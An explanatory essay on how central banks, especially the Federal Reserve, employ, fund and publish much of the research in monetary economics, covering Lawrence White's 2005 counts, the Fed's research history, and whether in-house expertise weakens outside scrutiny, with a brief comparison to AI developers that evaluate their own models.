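# Central bank dominance of research in monetary economics, and the comparison with AI developers

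## Why it matters who does the research on a central bank

A central bank is the public institution that sets monetary policy for a country or a group of countries that share a currency. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) does this for the United States, the European Central Bank for the euro area, and the Bank of England for the United Kingdom. Monetary policy mostly means steering short-term interest rates. A central bank lowers them when weak spending threatens jobs and raises them when spending exceeds what the economy can produce and prices rise.

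Central banks employ many of the economists who study monetary policy. They pay or host many of the others, and they publish much of what both groups write. So when a legislator asks whether a central bank's policy worked, the expert who answers may have worked for a central bank and may hope to do so again. People have worried about this since at least 1980, when the economist Edward Kane observed that Fed officials naturally promote the kind of staff research they find useful. Lawrence White (2005) collected Kane's remark and several like it in *The Federal Reserve System's Influence on Research in Monetary Economics*, then tried to measure the extent of the Fed's influence on the field.

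### What a central bank decides

Congress has told the Fed to promote maximum employment and stable prices, and the Fed judges that inflation of 2 percent a year best fits both goals. A committee of its governors and some of its regional presidents sets a target for the federal funds rate, the interest rate banks pay to borrow from one another overnight. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy*, a guide for general readers, a change in that rate quickly affects the interest on floating-rate mortgages and credit lines. Long-term rates, which matter more for buying a house or building a factory, also depend on what people expect the Fed to do in later years. Share prices and the exchange rate move too, and households and firms eventually change their spending.

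When the short-term interest rate is already close to zero, a central bank has little room to cut it and may turn to quantitative easing (QE), in which it creates money to buy very large amounts of bonds, mostly government bonds. The purchases raise bond prices, which lowers long-term interest rates. The sellers tend to put their cash into shares and other assets, which raises the prices of those assets too. The Bank of England's purchases were due to reach £895 billion by the end of 2021, or around 40 percent of the United Kingdom's yearly output, according to a House of Lords Library briefing.

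According to the Federal Reserve's *How We Conduct Monetary Policy*, Congress sets the Fed's goals and leaves it free to choose how to pursue them, and in return the Fed explains itself in public. Its chair testifies before congressional committees twice a year. Much of the check on the Fed therefore consists of people judging afterward whether its actions worked, which is hard.

### Why the judging falls to experts

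Monetary economists study what drives inflation, how a change in interest rates spreads through the economy, and which indicators a central bank should watch. Some ask larger questions, such as whether the law should bind the central bank to a fixed rule, whether a gold standard would work better, or whether a country needs a central bank at all.

Even the narrower questions have an awkward feature. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021), in *Fifty shades of QE*, define the effect of QE on output as

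(Y − Ŷ) / Ŷ

where Y is the output that the economy actually produced and Ŷ is the output it would have produced without QE. Statisticians can measure Y, with some error. Nobody can measure Ŷ, so an economist has to estimate it with a model. Suppose output stands at 101. If one economist's model puts Ŷ at 100, QE raised output by 1 percent. If another's puts it at 101, QE did nothing. Both have the same data in front of them, and a member of the public has no way to tell from experience which of them is right.

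In 2021 the Economic Affairs Committee of the House of Lords heard conflicting evidence on QE. One witness said its power against weak investment and growth "appears to be negligible", while the Bank of England said studies tend to find "meaningful impacts on both GDP and inflation". After comparing its sources, the committee concluded that QE had had a limited effect on the wider economy, and that central bank research tended to show QE in a better light than academic work did. The Bank replied that, on its own reading of the literature, the effect was larger than the committee had concluded, so by then they disagreed largely about whose research to believe.

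The argument continues in the United States, where the Fed held about $6.8 trillion in assets in October 2026. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, thinks large bond holdings distort markets, but others inside and outside the Fed dispute this, according to Reuters' *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year* (2026).

### How an institution can shape a field of research

The most obvious way for a central bank to influence research is to hire researchers. A staff economist works full time for the bank and divides the time between research and policy work. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in Washington has more than 500 researchers, over 400 of them economists with doctorates, according to the Federal Reserve's *Meet the Researchers*. They write for academic journals and prepare forecasts for the officials who set interest rates. In 2008, a Federal Reserve careers page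 said that Board economists' duties included helping to prepare testimony to Congress. The people who study monetary policy may therefore also help explain it to the legislators who are meant to judge it.

A central bank can reach academics without hiring them by paying or hosting them for a while as visiting scholars, often while they keep a university job. White reports that a visit to the Fed usually lasted a week, or a dozen or so single days in a semester for someone who taught nearby. Banks commonly expected visitors who stayed a long time to write articles for their own journals, and let others do their own work. White, who was a visiting scholar at the Atlanta Fed in June 2003, thanks it in his paper, "fully aware of the irony".

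At an academic journal, an editor normally sends each submitted paper to a few other specialists, called referees, and decides whether to publish it based on their advice. Central banks run their own research journals, and their staff write most of the articles. Nearly all of these journals are free, which makes them popular with teachers. Central banks also hold conferences, where the host has some say over the topics. Anthony Santomero, then president of the Philadelphia Fed, used one in 2002 to tell academics that the payments system deserved more of their attention.

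Academic journals are formally separate from central banks, but their editors often have central bank ties. Journals recruit productive monetary economists as editors and central banks recruit them as visitors, so the two often choose the same people. White found that most editors of two leading journals listed Fed positions on their CVs. This overlap can affect research without anyone planning it, because authors who hope to publish will consider who will read their papers.

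Control of data is harder to document. Fabo and colleagues cite the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that wanting access to private data can corrupt academic research. His argument is about economists in general, but it fits a central bank that holds confidential records on commercial banks. A researcher who needs those records again next year has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever grants access.

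### Four mechanisms that could change the findings

A central bank can influence a field without biasing its findings. White himself allows that visiting scholars may write exactly the papers they would have written anyway. Some further mechanism is needed for the findings to change, and there are four main possibilities.

The most innocent explanation for differences between central bankers and academics is selection. People who believe that policy can do a lot of good may prefer to work at a central bank, while sceptics stay in universities. Each group then gives a little more weight to evidence that fits what it already thought, and gets feedback from colleagues who think the same. Fabo and colleagues treat this as the benign explanation, and say they have no direct evidence for or against it.

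Career concerns can influence research even when they are unjustified. An economist who sees even a small chance that an unwelcome result will jeopardize her promotion or her job has a reason to check that result more harshly than a welcome one, or to pick another topic. Her boss may feel the same pressure and hesitate to defend her paper in front of the bank's board. Economists outside the bank can feel it too. White quotes Milton Friedman's view, from a Minneapolis Fed magazine, that anyone who wanted to get ahead in monetary research would be "disinclined to criticize the major employer in the field".

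In pre-publication review, the employer reads a paper before release and can ask for changes or refuse it. Fabo and colleagues surveyed the heads of research at 24 central banks and found that management always reviewed papers before release at 38 percent of them, and often did so at another 21 percent. Most reviews may only catch mistakes, but review can skew what the public sees even if nobody alters a number. Suppose five teams honestly estimate the effect of a policy and get 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 percent, an average of 1. If the bank holds back only the lowest estimate, readers see an average of 1.25, even though every paper they read is sound. As an example of blocking, Fabo and colleagues cite a study from the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries. The study found that aid payments were followed by jumps in the recipient countries' deposits in offshore havens. It passed internal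 review, and then, according to *The Economist*, senior officials blocked it. The World Bank released it in February 2020 after a long delay.

Crowding out changes which questions people ask. The number of monetary economists is limited, at least in the short run, so if a central bank rewards work on how best to run the present system, fewer of them will work on alternatives to it. White adds that research has network effects: the more people study a topic, the more a newcomer gains by joining them, so the Fed's influence extends even to economists it has never paid. Lee Hoskins, a former president of the Cleveland Fed, was puzzled that economists had written much more about the Fed's operating procedures than about the value of a binding commitment to stable prices, which he thought mattered far more. The likely result is a status quo bias, in which research takes the existing institutions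 for granted, even if every individual paper is correct.

These mechanisms need to be distinguished because the same evidence may bear on some and not others. Fabo and colleagues compared what central bankers and academics found about QE and showed that central bankers reported larger effects, but selection, career concerns and review could each produce such a gap. Crowding out would not show up in the comparison, since the papers that would reveal it do not exist. And if the academics are hoping for an invitation from the central bank, the gap will understate the bias.

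None of this requires researchers to act in bad faith, and White says he does not mean to imply that those at the Fed do. An economist can report exactly what she believes and still owe her job, her topic and the paper's publication to the institution she is writing about.

### Self-confirming judgment and independent scrutiny

A steward is a body that looks after a system on other people's behalf, as a central bank looks after a currency. A favourable verdict on a steward is a self-confirming judgment if it comes mainly from people the steward employs, funds or selects. The verdict may be correct, but outsiders cannot learn much from it.

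For example, suppose a reader thinks a policy is equally likely to have worked or failed. If researchers would report success 90 percent of the time when it worked and 30 percent of the time when it failed, a favourable report should raise the reader's confidence that it worked from 50 to 75 percent. If those rates were 95 and 85 percent, the same report should raise it only to about 53 percent.

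Often the best-informed judge is also the least detached. Ben Bernanke chaired the Fed when it adopted QE and has since strongly endorsed the policy. Fabo and colleagues point out that he is exceptionally qualified to assess it, and that it is an important part of his legacy. Shutting such people out would throw away knowledge that nobody else has. A more practical course is to ask how much hold the steward has over whoever is judging it, which breaks down into five questions:

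1. Who appoints the judge?
2. Who pays?
3. Who grants access to the evidence?
4. Who may stop publication?
5. Who offers the next job?

When a company tests its own blood-pressure pill, it may pick and pay the doctors, keep the patient records and have a contract that lets it withhold the results. It may also be the firm most likely to hire those doctors afterwards. A sensible patient would then want a second trial, even if every doctor involved were honest. It would be better for a public agency to choose and pay the doctors, but if the company still kept the records, the doctors would see only what it showed them.

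Fabo and colleagues also compare central bank research with research sponsored by the drug industry, which many studies have found tends to reach conclusions that suit the industry. Central bank economists have even closer ties to the institution they study, because it employs them. The comparison is limited because a central bank doesn't sell a product, and a strong wish to protect its reputation may keep its research honest. White replies, in effect, that the Fed still has interests to defend, including the income it earns from issuing money and its freedom to set policy as it sees fit.

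In practice, judges tend to do well on some of the questions and badly on others. The Bank of England could not appoint the Lords committee, pay it or stop its report. But the committee complained that the Bank published too little detail on how QE works for Parliament and the public to hold it to account, which is a failure on the third question. The "independent evaluation office", which is part of the Bank, reported in January 2021 that the Bank had carried out QE effectively, but also told it to improve its technical understanding of the policy. At the Fed, Warsh recently chose outsiders to lead five reviews. Reuters' *Fed's Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review* (2026) contrasts this with the more internal reviews of recent years, though the Fed still made the appointments.

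A judge who scores well on all five can still be wrong. Academics have to publish to keep their careers, and journals prefer papers that find an effect, so even a professor with no ties to any central bank has a motive to report that QE had one.

The question is whether concentrating expertise in a central bank weakens the check on it. The same question arises for artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also employ researchers in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. They also test their own models for dangerous abilities. But these companies compete with one another, while a central bank is a public body with a legal mandate and no rival in its own currency, so an answer for central banks may not apply to AI developers.

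## How the Federal Reserve and European central banks built research departments

Central banks have not always wanted economists. In 1925 a Bank of England official, writing about plans to hire one, warned that a candidate who had followed John Maynard Keynes "in his progressive decline and fall" would be "worse than useless". In 1958 the Bank's governor, Lord Cobbold, still insisted that he ran "a bank, and not a study group". Goutsmedt, Sergi and Acosta report both remarks in *Economists, Economic Knowledge, and Central Banks* and argue that economists stayed somewhat marginal in central banks until around the 1990s. Their position at the Fed began to change in the 1960s, and much of the pressure came from the Fed's academic critics.

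### The Federal Reserve Board and its critics

The Board had employed economists in a research division since 1918. *The transformation of economic analysis at the Board of Governors* (Acosta and Cherrier, 2021) uses archives and interviews with former staff to describe what those economists did. They mostly gathered statistics on banks and credit, and they were very good at recognising when a boom or a slump had turned. They did not forecast. Winfield Riefler, an influential assistant to the chairman, held to a rule that the Fed neither made forecasts nor discussed them, and he did not retire until 1959.

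The officials they advised were mostly bankers, lawyers and businessmen. William McChesney Martin, Fed chairman from 1951 to 1970, had earlier run the New York Stock Exchange. He thought a good central banker read the "tone and feel" of the markets, and that putting numbers on policy would lead to more mistakes.

By the early 1960s this approach was under attack from several sides. President Kennedy's economic advisers, including the Yale economist James Tobin, kept telling him that interest rates were too high. Wright Patman, who chaired the House banking committee, wanted to abolish the Fed's policy committee and put the Treasury back in charge of monetary policy. He held hearings in 1964 and commissioned a study from two academics, Karl Brunner and Allan Meltzer. Unlike Tobin, they wanted the Fed to target a growth rate for the money supply, but they shared his main complaint that the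 Fed had plenty of data and no tested theory of how its actions affected the economy. They found that Fed officials watched bank reserves, short-term rates, long-term yields and several kinds of "credit", with no consistent idea of how these fitted together.

Sherman Maisel, a Berkeley professor who became a Fed governor in 1965, later described the effect: "Specific accusations of bad judgment could no longer be countered by generalities." Modern economics might help the Fed make better decisions, and it would give the Fed better answers for Congress. These two reasons for adopting it are hard to separate, and they recur at nearly every central bank that historians have studied.

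### Who came in

Acosta and Cherrier count five governors appointed by Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson. Four were economists, and three of those four had doctorates. In 1951 only one of the twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents had a doctorate in economics. Five did in 1970, and a majority did by 1975.

The formal qualifications of the research division's senior officials changed less. Of 17 who had joined before Martin's time, 8 had doctorates, and by the end of his tenure 13 of 20 did. The division also grew, from 4 senior posts in the early 1950s to 18 in 1975. In 1966 its director put its total staff at about 180, about half of them economists or senior research assistants.

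Acosta and Cherrier think the doctorates were a symptom of the change rather than its cause. Daniel Brill, who directed the division for most of the 1960s and protected its model builders, had no doctorate. Frank de Leeuw, who led the model building, got his from Harvard in 1965 while on the Board's staff. His dissertation included a model he had built there, which makes it hard to classify as either university research or central bank research.

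Despite his doubts, Martin wanted better contact with universities. From 1964, within a few years of the attacks, the Board held regular meetings with academic consultants and invited its best-known critics to Washington. Tobin came to the first meeting, Milton Friedman visited a few weeks later, and Meltzer attended later meetings.

### A model built with the universities

The main product of this period was a large macroeconometric model, a set of equations describing the whole economy, with numbers estimated from past data. Suppose one equation implies that a rise in mortgage rates will cut spending on new houses by $2 billion. Builders then earn $2 billion less. If, in another equation, people spend half of each dollar they earn, spending falls by a further $1 billion, then by $0.5 billion, and so on, for a total fall of $4 billion. If people spend 60 cents of each dollar instead, the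 total is $5 billion.

De Leeuw had started with the financial part of a model that more than 20 researchers from universities, government and elsewhere were building together. His part had 19 equations for seven financial markets and included the tools the Fed used, such as the reserves it required banks to hold. In 1966 the Board merged its project with that of two academics, Albert Ando of the University of Pennsylvania and Franco Modigliani of MIT. They disagreed with Friedman about whether monetary policy or government budgets had more effect on the economy, and they hoped a detailed model would settle the dispute. The Board paid for the joint work until the end of 1970.

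The academics preferred to keep improving each equation, while the Board's staff needed a working model and had their own version running in November 1967, almost a year before the academics did. Brill warned Modigliani that publicity for strange early results could cause "distinct embarrassment to the System", and wanted it made clear that the results did not represent the Board's views.

From June 1964, members of the policy committee received a green-covered book of staff projections before each meeting. From late 1965 they also received a blue one, which came to set out three policy options, A, B and C. At first the staff made their forecasts without a model. James Pierce, a Board econometrician, recalled the method as "You just stare at the wall and figure out what's going to happen". When the model's forecasts became available, around the end of 1967, the staff combined them with this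 kind of judgment.

In 1968 Johnson brought in a temporary tax increase to curb inflation. The staff predicted that spending would fall, which was an argument against tightening monetary policy further, but spending held up and inflation got worse. Martin felt misled and complained of a disease called "statisticalitis", and Brill left in 1969. Economists at the Reserve Banks of St. Louis and Minneapolis were also attacking the model.

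The next chairman, Arthur Burns, was a well-known academic economist, but he didn't see much value in the model either. According to Pierce, Burns told a senior staff member what he wanted, and the staff then wrote it up as option B. "The decisions were made ahead of time," Pierce said. Pierce had fallen out badly with Burns, so his account alone would be weak evidence, but another former adviser, Peter Keir, remembered something similar. If they are right, the committee was reading a document that looked like analysis but partly recorded a decision Burns had already made.

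### "Scientization" at the Bank of England and the ECB

The political scientist Martin Marcussen called the growing role of science in central banks "scientization". In 2006 he meant that central banks had gone from applying scientific methods to producing them, but by 2009 he was describing something closer to dogma in scientific language. In *Not a steamroller, a 3D process*, Goutsmedt, Sergi and colleagues (2025) therefore split the idea into using science to make policy, contributing to science, and using science to justify decisions. They then checked whether the three rose together at the Bank of England. They used 1,415 research documents and 1,311 speeches from 1972 to 2019, the careers of 368 staff economists, a database of journal articles, and 23 interviews with present and former staff and policymakers.

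The three did not rise at the same time. In the 1980s the Bank's economists were known internationally for their statistical work. Around the end of the decade they published more in academic journals than the staff of any other central bank except the Fed. But the government still had the final say on interest rates, and the economists' models had little to do with the Bank's policy.

In 1992 the Bank of England became responsible for publishing a quarterly report with inflation forecasts. Its chief economist, Mervyn King, asked for "a high-powered team of economists", most of them with doctorates, and the Bank started hiring them. The Bank then published fewer journal articles, because King wanted the new economists to work on policy. Even so, a former executive recalled that in the late 1990s the Bank had staff writing papers worthy of Harvard or MIT, "but, actually, we got no one that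 can do a forecast".

Publishing picked up in the early 2000s, dropped during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and rose again after 2014, when a new governor, Mark Carney, reorganised research. Staff can now apply to spend six months in a "Research Hub" working on their own papers. *Six Decades of Economic Research at the Bank of England*, a history by several of the same researchers, attributes these swings to the Bank's changing duties, its organisation and its executives' attitudes to economics.

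The ECB, which opened in 1998, gave research its own unit with full-time staff. This probably explains why its economists' published output rose during the crisis while that of the Bank of England's economists fell. The ECB's economists were already publishing much more than the Bank's in the early 2000s. The sociologists Stephanie Mudge and Antoine Vauchez, who studied the ECB, saw a broad shift among central banks towards behaving more like academic research centres. The evidence from London suggests that this description fits the ECB better than the Bank of England.

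Claveau and Dion (2018), in *Quantifying Central Banks' Scientization*, found that central banks as a group have expanded their research staffs and publish a rising share of the articles in specialist monetary journals, and that those articles now tend to have more impact than articles from elsewhere. Acosta and Cherrier cite Claveau and Dion's estimate that economists in the Fed's research departments make up nearly half of the money and banking economists listed by the American Economic Association. That estimate doesn't cover Europe. The finding on impact is also a little ambiguous if impact means citations, since a large group of people who read each other's papers will tend to cite each other.

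### The case for research inside a central bank

The simplest argument for a research department is that a central bank needs someone who can tell good research from bad. For this reason, King wanted staff who knew the academic literature. When the Bank of England gained control of interest rates in 1997, four of the nine seats on its new rate-setting committee went to people from outside the Bank. Some were accomplished academics, and they quickly exposed problems in the staff's forecasting model. A former executive recalled some of those meetings as "a bit of a disaster". The staff had to become good enough to answer the academics' criticisms.

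Good staff can also resist a bad idea from outside. In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government set a strict target for the growth of the money supply, a policy that owed a lot to Friedman. Bank of England officials were reluctant because they thought the link between that measure of money and inflation was too unstable. Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank, had already made the general point, now called Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. The officials turned out to be largely right about the link, and the Fed gave up a similar target in 1982.

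Academics may also neglect questions that matter for policy. Charles Bean, a later chief economist at the Bank of England, said that working close to policy kept researchers away from "the problems of the self-referential literature". De Leeuw's financial equations are a good example of what he meant, since earlier models described the financial sector in much less detail. In Italy most academic economists distrusted econometrics, so the central bank built the first sizeable model of the Italian economy, and universities followed.

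But central bank researchers can neglect important questions too. When the Bank of England turned to QE in 2009, the standard models were little help because they handled financial markets poorly. A staff economist recalled going back to research that Tobin and others had done in the 1960s and 1970s. Goutsmedt, Sergi and Acosta note that central banks had themselves done much of the work of developing those standard models.

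Finally, ideas have flowed into central banks from universities, so a large research staff need not mean a closed shop. Blinder (2020), in *What does Jerome Powell know that William McChesney Martin did not*, asks how far academic research changed the Fed's practice over fifty years, on matters such as inflation targets, communication, and rules versus discretion. (Alan Blinder is a Princeton professor and a former vice chairman of the Fed, so he has seen the traffic from both ends.)

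One idea that moved from universities to central banks is the time-consistency problem, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made famous in 1977. Suppose a central bank promises low inflation and workers accept small pay rises as a result. Once wages are set, the bank is tempted to let prices rise faster, because labour then becomes cheaper and firms hire more. Workers expect this and ask for bigger rises from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Academic economists later proposed handing policy to an independent central bank that would be less tempted, an argument that central banks found very welcome.

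By the late 1990s central bankers and academic macroeconomists largely agreed about monetary policy, though it is difficult to say who had persuaded whom. Marvin Goodfriend and Robert King, economists with ties to both the University of Virginia and the Richmond Fed, named the new consensus in a paper they presented at a Bank of England workshop. They noted that its conclusions matched what central bankers were saying in public. But the two groups shared staff, conferences and training, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they were right than it would have been if they had worked separately.

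### Research as a source of authority

Marcussen and others suspect that central banks do research partly to make their decisions hard to dispute. One way to test this is to look at how a bank uses its research. A bank that mainly wants authority will publicise its research and may ignore it when making decisions, while a bank that mainly wants better decisions will use the research and care less who hears about it.

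The clearest case of the first kind is the Bank of Italy around 1970. Its governor, Guido Carli, promoted the new model in person, sent out copies and encouraged press coverage. The historian Antonella Rancan, whose work Goutsmedt, Sergi and Acosta draw on, concludes that he meant it as a defence against political pressure and criticism. In making policy, one observer recalled, "models were pushed aside" and officials used the telephone. The Bank of England of the 1980s looks similar. It had adopted its first large model in the 1970s mainly to compete with the Treasury's, and Goutsmedt and colleagues believe it encouraged publication so that people would take its expertise seriously. In 2014 the Bank put this motive in writing when it listed "increase the Bank's external profile and influence" as one of two aims for its research, alongside informing policy.

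Mudge and Vauchez similarly claim that research helps the ECB keep its distance from national politics and from bargaining between governments in Brussels. That is plausible, though the ECB's large output of papers would look the same if its managers simply valued good research.

Other evidence points the other way. King hired people for policy work in the 1990s, and the Bank published fewer journal articles as a result. Brill, at the Fed, tried to keep the Board's name off his model's early results. The Bank of England's speeches are mixed evidence. None cited research in the 1980s, and more than half have in recent years. But the Bank's leaders cite less research when speaking to business audiences than to academics and other central bankers, and governors cite less than other members of the rate-setting committee. If they were using science to overawe the public, one would expect the opposite.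 They could still be using it to win over other experts, who are the people most likely to judge the Bank's work.

In-house research hasn't been very effective at putting the Bank of England's decisions beyond argument. The Lords committee that questioned the Bank's research on quantitative easing in 2021 included Mervyn King, who had been governor when the Bank adopted the policy. In the first years of the rate-setting committee, some of its outside members complained to the *Financial Times* when King would not disclose details of the Bank's modelling and forecasting. The Bank gave the outside members their own research staff, who helped them check its forecasts.

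## Lawrence White's count of the Federal Reserve's share of monetary research

The Fed's research departments began to fill with academically trained economists in the 1960s. By 2002 they had about 495 full-time economists, according to White's count from the websites of the Board and the twelve Reserve Banks. The best-known figure in his article is the Fed's 74 percent share of American articles on monetary policy. That figure is correct on his definitions but easy to misread.

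### Staff, visitors and conferences

Of the 495 economists, 220 worked for the Board and 275 for the Reserve Banks. White also estimated how many economists in the top 50 American economics departments worked on macroeconomics, money or banking. He counted 99 in the top ten departments and 57 in those ranked 41st to 50th. That is an average of 7.8 per department, or about 390 across all 50. By this estimate, the Fed had 27 percent more economists than the 50 departments had in these fields.

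The comparison is rough. Some of the Fed's economists worked on other subjects, though many of the professors also listed money or banking as only one of several interests. Staff economists do policy work as well as research. At two Reserve Banks they reported spending about half their time on basic research, and at the Chicago Fed answers ranged from 10 to 100 percent. But professors also have to teach, and White thought, based on his own conversations, that a typical Reserve Bank economist had at least as much time for research as a professor teaching three or four courses a year.

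He also found 132 academics on the Fed's lists of visiting scholars and consultants, which is probably an undercount. The Atlanta Fed's website listed 3 visitors, but the head of one of its research groups told him that 26 people had each visited for at least five days in 2002. The Reserve Banks relied on visitors to very different degrees. New York had 49 staff economists and 14 visitors, while Minneapolis had 7 staff economists and 25 visitors.

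In the same year the Fed sponsored or co-sponsored at least 29 conferences, where American academics made 328 appearances as speakers. Its research periodicals published 244 articles. Fed publications also supplied 31 of the 32 pieces in a book of readings that accompanied the leading textbook on money and banking. One of the book's editors, Frederic Mishkin, had been research director at the New York Fed, though White suspects that the articles were chosen more because they were free.

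### Where the 74 percent comes from

To measure output, White used the December 2002 issue of e-JEL, an electronic index that lists recent economics articles under subject codes that their authors choose. He left out articles in languages other than English and calculated two ratios for each subject.

The narrow ratio measures what the Fed produced:

(F + A) / (F + A + U)

In the category for monetary policy and central banking, White counted 60 articles in the Fed's own periodicals and 4 in American academic journals with at least one author who listed the Fed as an employer. Another 20 articles in those journals were by American academics with no such co-author. The Fed therefore produced 64 of the 84 articles, or 76 percent. The well-known figure of 74 percent also includes a small category on monetary systems, in which the Fed produced 4 of 8 articles, bringing the total to 68 of 92.

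The broad ratio, which measures affiliation, also counts an article if any of its academic authors had ever been a staff economist, visiting scholar, consultant or adviser at the Fed. A week's visit twenty years earlier counts as much as a career at the Board. White looked for these posts in online CVs and dropped the articles for which he could find no CV. Of the 20 academic articles on monetary policy, 12 had an author with a past Fed post, 4 did not, and 4 were dropped. The broad ratio was therefore 76 of 80, or 95 percent.

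Without the Fed's own periodicals, the narrow ratio falls from 64 of 84 to 4 of 24, or 17 percent. The headline figure depends almost entirely on those periodicals, which supplied 60 of the 64 Fed articles. Some of them looked more like newsletters than academic journals, yet the count gives each of their articles the same weight as a paper in a leading journal. By this count, Fed economists wrote or co-wrote about a sixth of what academic journals published on monetary policy, not the three-quarters that a reader could easily infer from the 74 percent figure.

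The 17 percent figure is also sensitive to small changes in the count, since it rests on only 24 articles. White counted one issue a year of the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* as a Fed periodical because it carries papers from a conference the Cleveland Fed sponsors. Classifying that issue as academic instead could change the figure noticeably.

His second measure gives larger samples. He sorted five years of articles in three academic journals, from 1998 to 2002, in the same way.

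| Articles counted | Narrow ratio (Fed produced) | Broad ratio (Fed affiliated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monetary policy, all American journals, December 2002 | 64 of 84 (76%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| The same without Fed periodicals | 4 of 24 (17%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| *Journal of Monetary Economics* | 53 of 172 (31%) | 115 of 143 (80%) |
| *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* | 61 of 156 (39%) | 104 of 137 (76%) |
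| *Journal of Macroeconomics* | 9 of 77 (12%) | 26 of 48 (54%) |

About a third is a better summary of the Fed's share of academic publishing than either 74 or 17 percent. Roughly a third of American articles in the two leading specialist journals had a Fed economist among their authors, which is still a very large share for a single employer. The broad ratio barely depends on the Fed's periodicals, but it measures a much looser connection to the Fed.

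All these ratios exclude articles by foreign and government economists, which White acknowledges makes the ratios higher. He excluded them because he wanted to describe the American discussion and because the Fed rarely hires such economists as visitors. American academic journals published 21 such articles on monetary policy, and including them lowers the 76 percent figure to 61 percent. Of all 260 articles in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, from any country, 53 had a Fed author, or 20 percent.

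### The editors

White found Fed affiliations for 9 of the 11 editors and associate editors of the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, and for 40 of the 46 at the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*. These affiliations again varied widely. Robert King, an editor of the first journal, had advised the Richmond Fed since 1984. Paul Evans, who managed the second, had been a visiting scholar at the San Francisco Fed for less than a year, ending in 1981. White counted one associate editor because of a consultancy in June 1999.

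The most direct conflict of interest arises when a journal editor works for the Fed. At the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*, 8 of the 43 associate editors were full-time Fed economists. Ben Bernanke kept editing the *American Economic Review*, one of the most important journals in economics, after he joined the Fed's Board in 2002. When White asked about this, the Board's staff replied that Bernanke stepped aside "in rare instances that raise conflict of interest questions".

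### Which questions Fed economists asked

The Fed could produce a large share of monetary research without changing its content, so White also looked at what its economists wrote about. Monetary economists have long debated whether central banks should follow rules or use discretion. Under a rule, the central bank commits itself to a formula or a fixed objective, as in Friedman's proposal that the money supply grow at the same rate every year. Under discretion, officials decide what to do at each meeting based on current conditions. Friedman's rule would stop them from creating extra money in a slump, even if they were sure it would help, but it would also stop them from breaking a promise of low inflation, a temptation Kydland and Prescott had described.

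One might expect central bankers to prefer discretion, since a rule takes decisions away from them. In Fed publications from 1998 to 2002, White counted 12 articles that favoured discretion and 6 that favoured rules. He admits that sorting them involved personal judgment.

This is weak evidence. White gives no matching count for academic journals, so professors may also have favoured discretion by two to one. If the other years were like 2002, the Fed published around 1,200 articles in the period, and only 18 of them took a side. Four of the six articles for rules appeared in the Richmond Fed's journal, and seven of the twelve for discretion came from Philadelphia and San Francisco. This pattern looks more like different schools of thought at different Reserve Banks than a position set in Washington.

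His subject counts are more useful because they include academics for comparison. The Fed produced 55 of the 68 American articles on the targets, instruments and effects of monetary policy. It also produced 4 of the 8 on monetary systems, the category for alternatives such as a gold standard, though two of those four were about retail payments. Monetary systems therefore made up 7 percent of the Fed's 59 articles in these two categories, compared with 24 percent of the 17 by academics. The difference is in the direction White expected, but the academic figure is based on four articles.

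White found no article in a Fed publication that called for abolishing, privatising or even restructuring the Fed. He found only one recent article that was guardedly favourable to the gold standard, and Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman at the time, had been less guarded in his own speeches. Yet Fed economists readily proposed sweeping changes to Fannie Mae, a mortgage company with government backing, and to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. This contrast is harder to dismiss than the count of rules and discretion, because the same people were writing for the same publications.

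Selection may account for some of this. In a comment on a post at Econlib (2012), the economist Richard Ebeling pointed out that someone who wants a gold standard, or a banking system with no central bank, is unlikely to apply for a job at the Fed. The absence of such articles is therefore not evidence that Fed economists studied the alternatives and rejected them.

Showing that the Fed changed the field as a whole is even harder. White says that nobody can observe a world in which the Fed spends nothing on research, so he can count its papers but can't directly measure its influence. Economists have the same problem when they try to measure the effects of QE. White's counts also can't show whether the unwritten research would have been worth having. One Fed economist who read a draft suggested that recent academic work on money had been largely useless to policymakers.

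### Friedman's charge

Milton Friedman said that ambitious researchers would avoid criticising the field's main employer. The remark appears in the Minneapolis Fed's *Shadowing the Shadows* (1993), a magazine article about the Shadow Open Market Committee, a panel of outside economists who regularly criticised the Fed. In the same article, he said that the Fed had a kind of oligopoly on monetary opinion. In a passage that Econlib quoted in 2012, he put the Fed's share of monetary specialists at roughly half and called this a major reason for its high public standing despite what he considered a poor record.

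Roughly half was a reasonable guess for the Fed's share, though perhaps high. White counted more Fed economists (495) than academics (390), but his academic count excludes everyone who worked outside the top 50 departments.

The same year, Friedman made a more specific charge in a letter to Robert Auerbach, a former investigator for the House banking committee. He wrote that employment at the Fed had biased research toward "noncontroversial technical papers on method", at the expense of papers on policy and its results. A researcher could satisfy an employer by choosing such topics without reaching any false conclusion. White's counts of papers by subject neither confirm nor refute Friedman's charge, because his category for policy instruments includes both technical papers and papers on how well policy worked.

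A Reserve Bank's own magazine printed Friedman's complaint, which weakens the complaint a little. The later careers of some of the critics also weaken it a little. William Poole and Robert Rasche both wrote papers for the Shadow committee in the early 1990s, and by 2005 Poole was president of the St. Louis Fed and Rasche was its research director. But both were established professors when they wrote those papers, and Friedman was worried about people who still had to advance their careers.

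### Ryan Grim's investigation

The argument reached a much wider audience in September 2009, a year after the financial crisis, when the reporter Ryan Grim published an investigation in the Huffington Post. A chapter in a book by Auerbach had prompted the investigation. Grim claimed that the Fed so dominated economics that real criticism of it had become "a career liability", and that this helped explain why economists had failed to see the crash coming.

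His main evidence was another count of editors. Interns searched the web for the CVs of 190 people on the boards of seven journals and found that 84 had worked for the Fed or still did. The Fed was paying 21 of them at the time. At the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, all 26 board members had past or present ties to the Fed, and 14 were on its payroll.

If nobody sat on two boards, the other six journals had 164 board members, of whom 58 (35 percent) had ever had a tie to the Fed and 7 (4 percent) were on its payroll. Grim's count therefore supports a claim about one specialist journal much better than his claim about all of economics.

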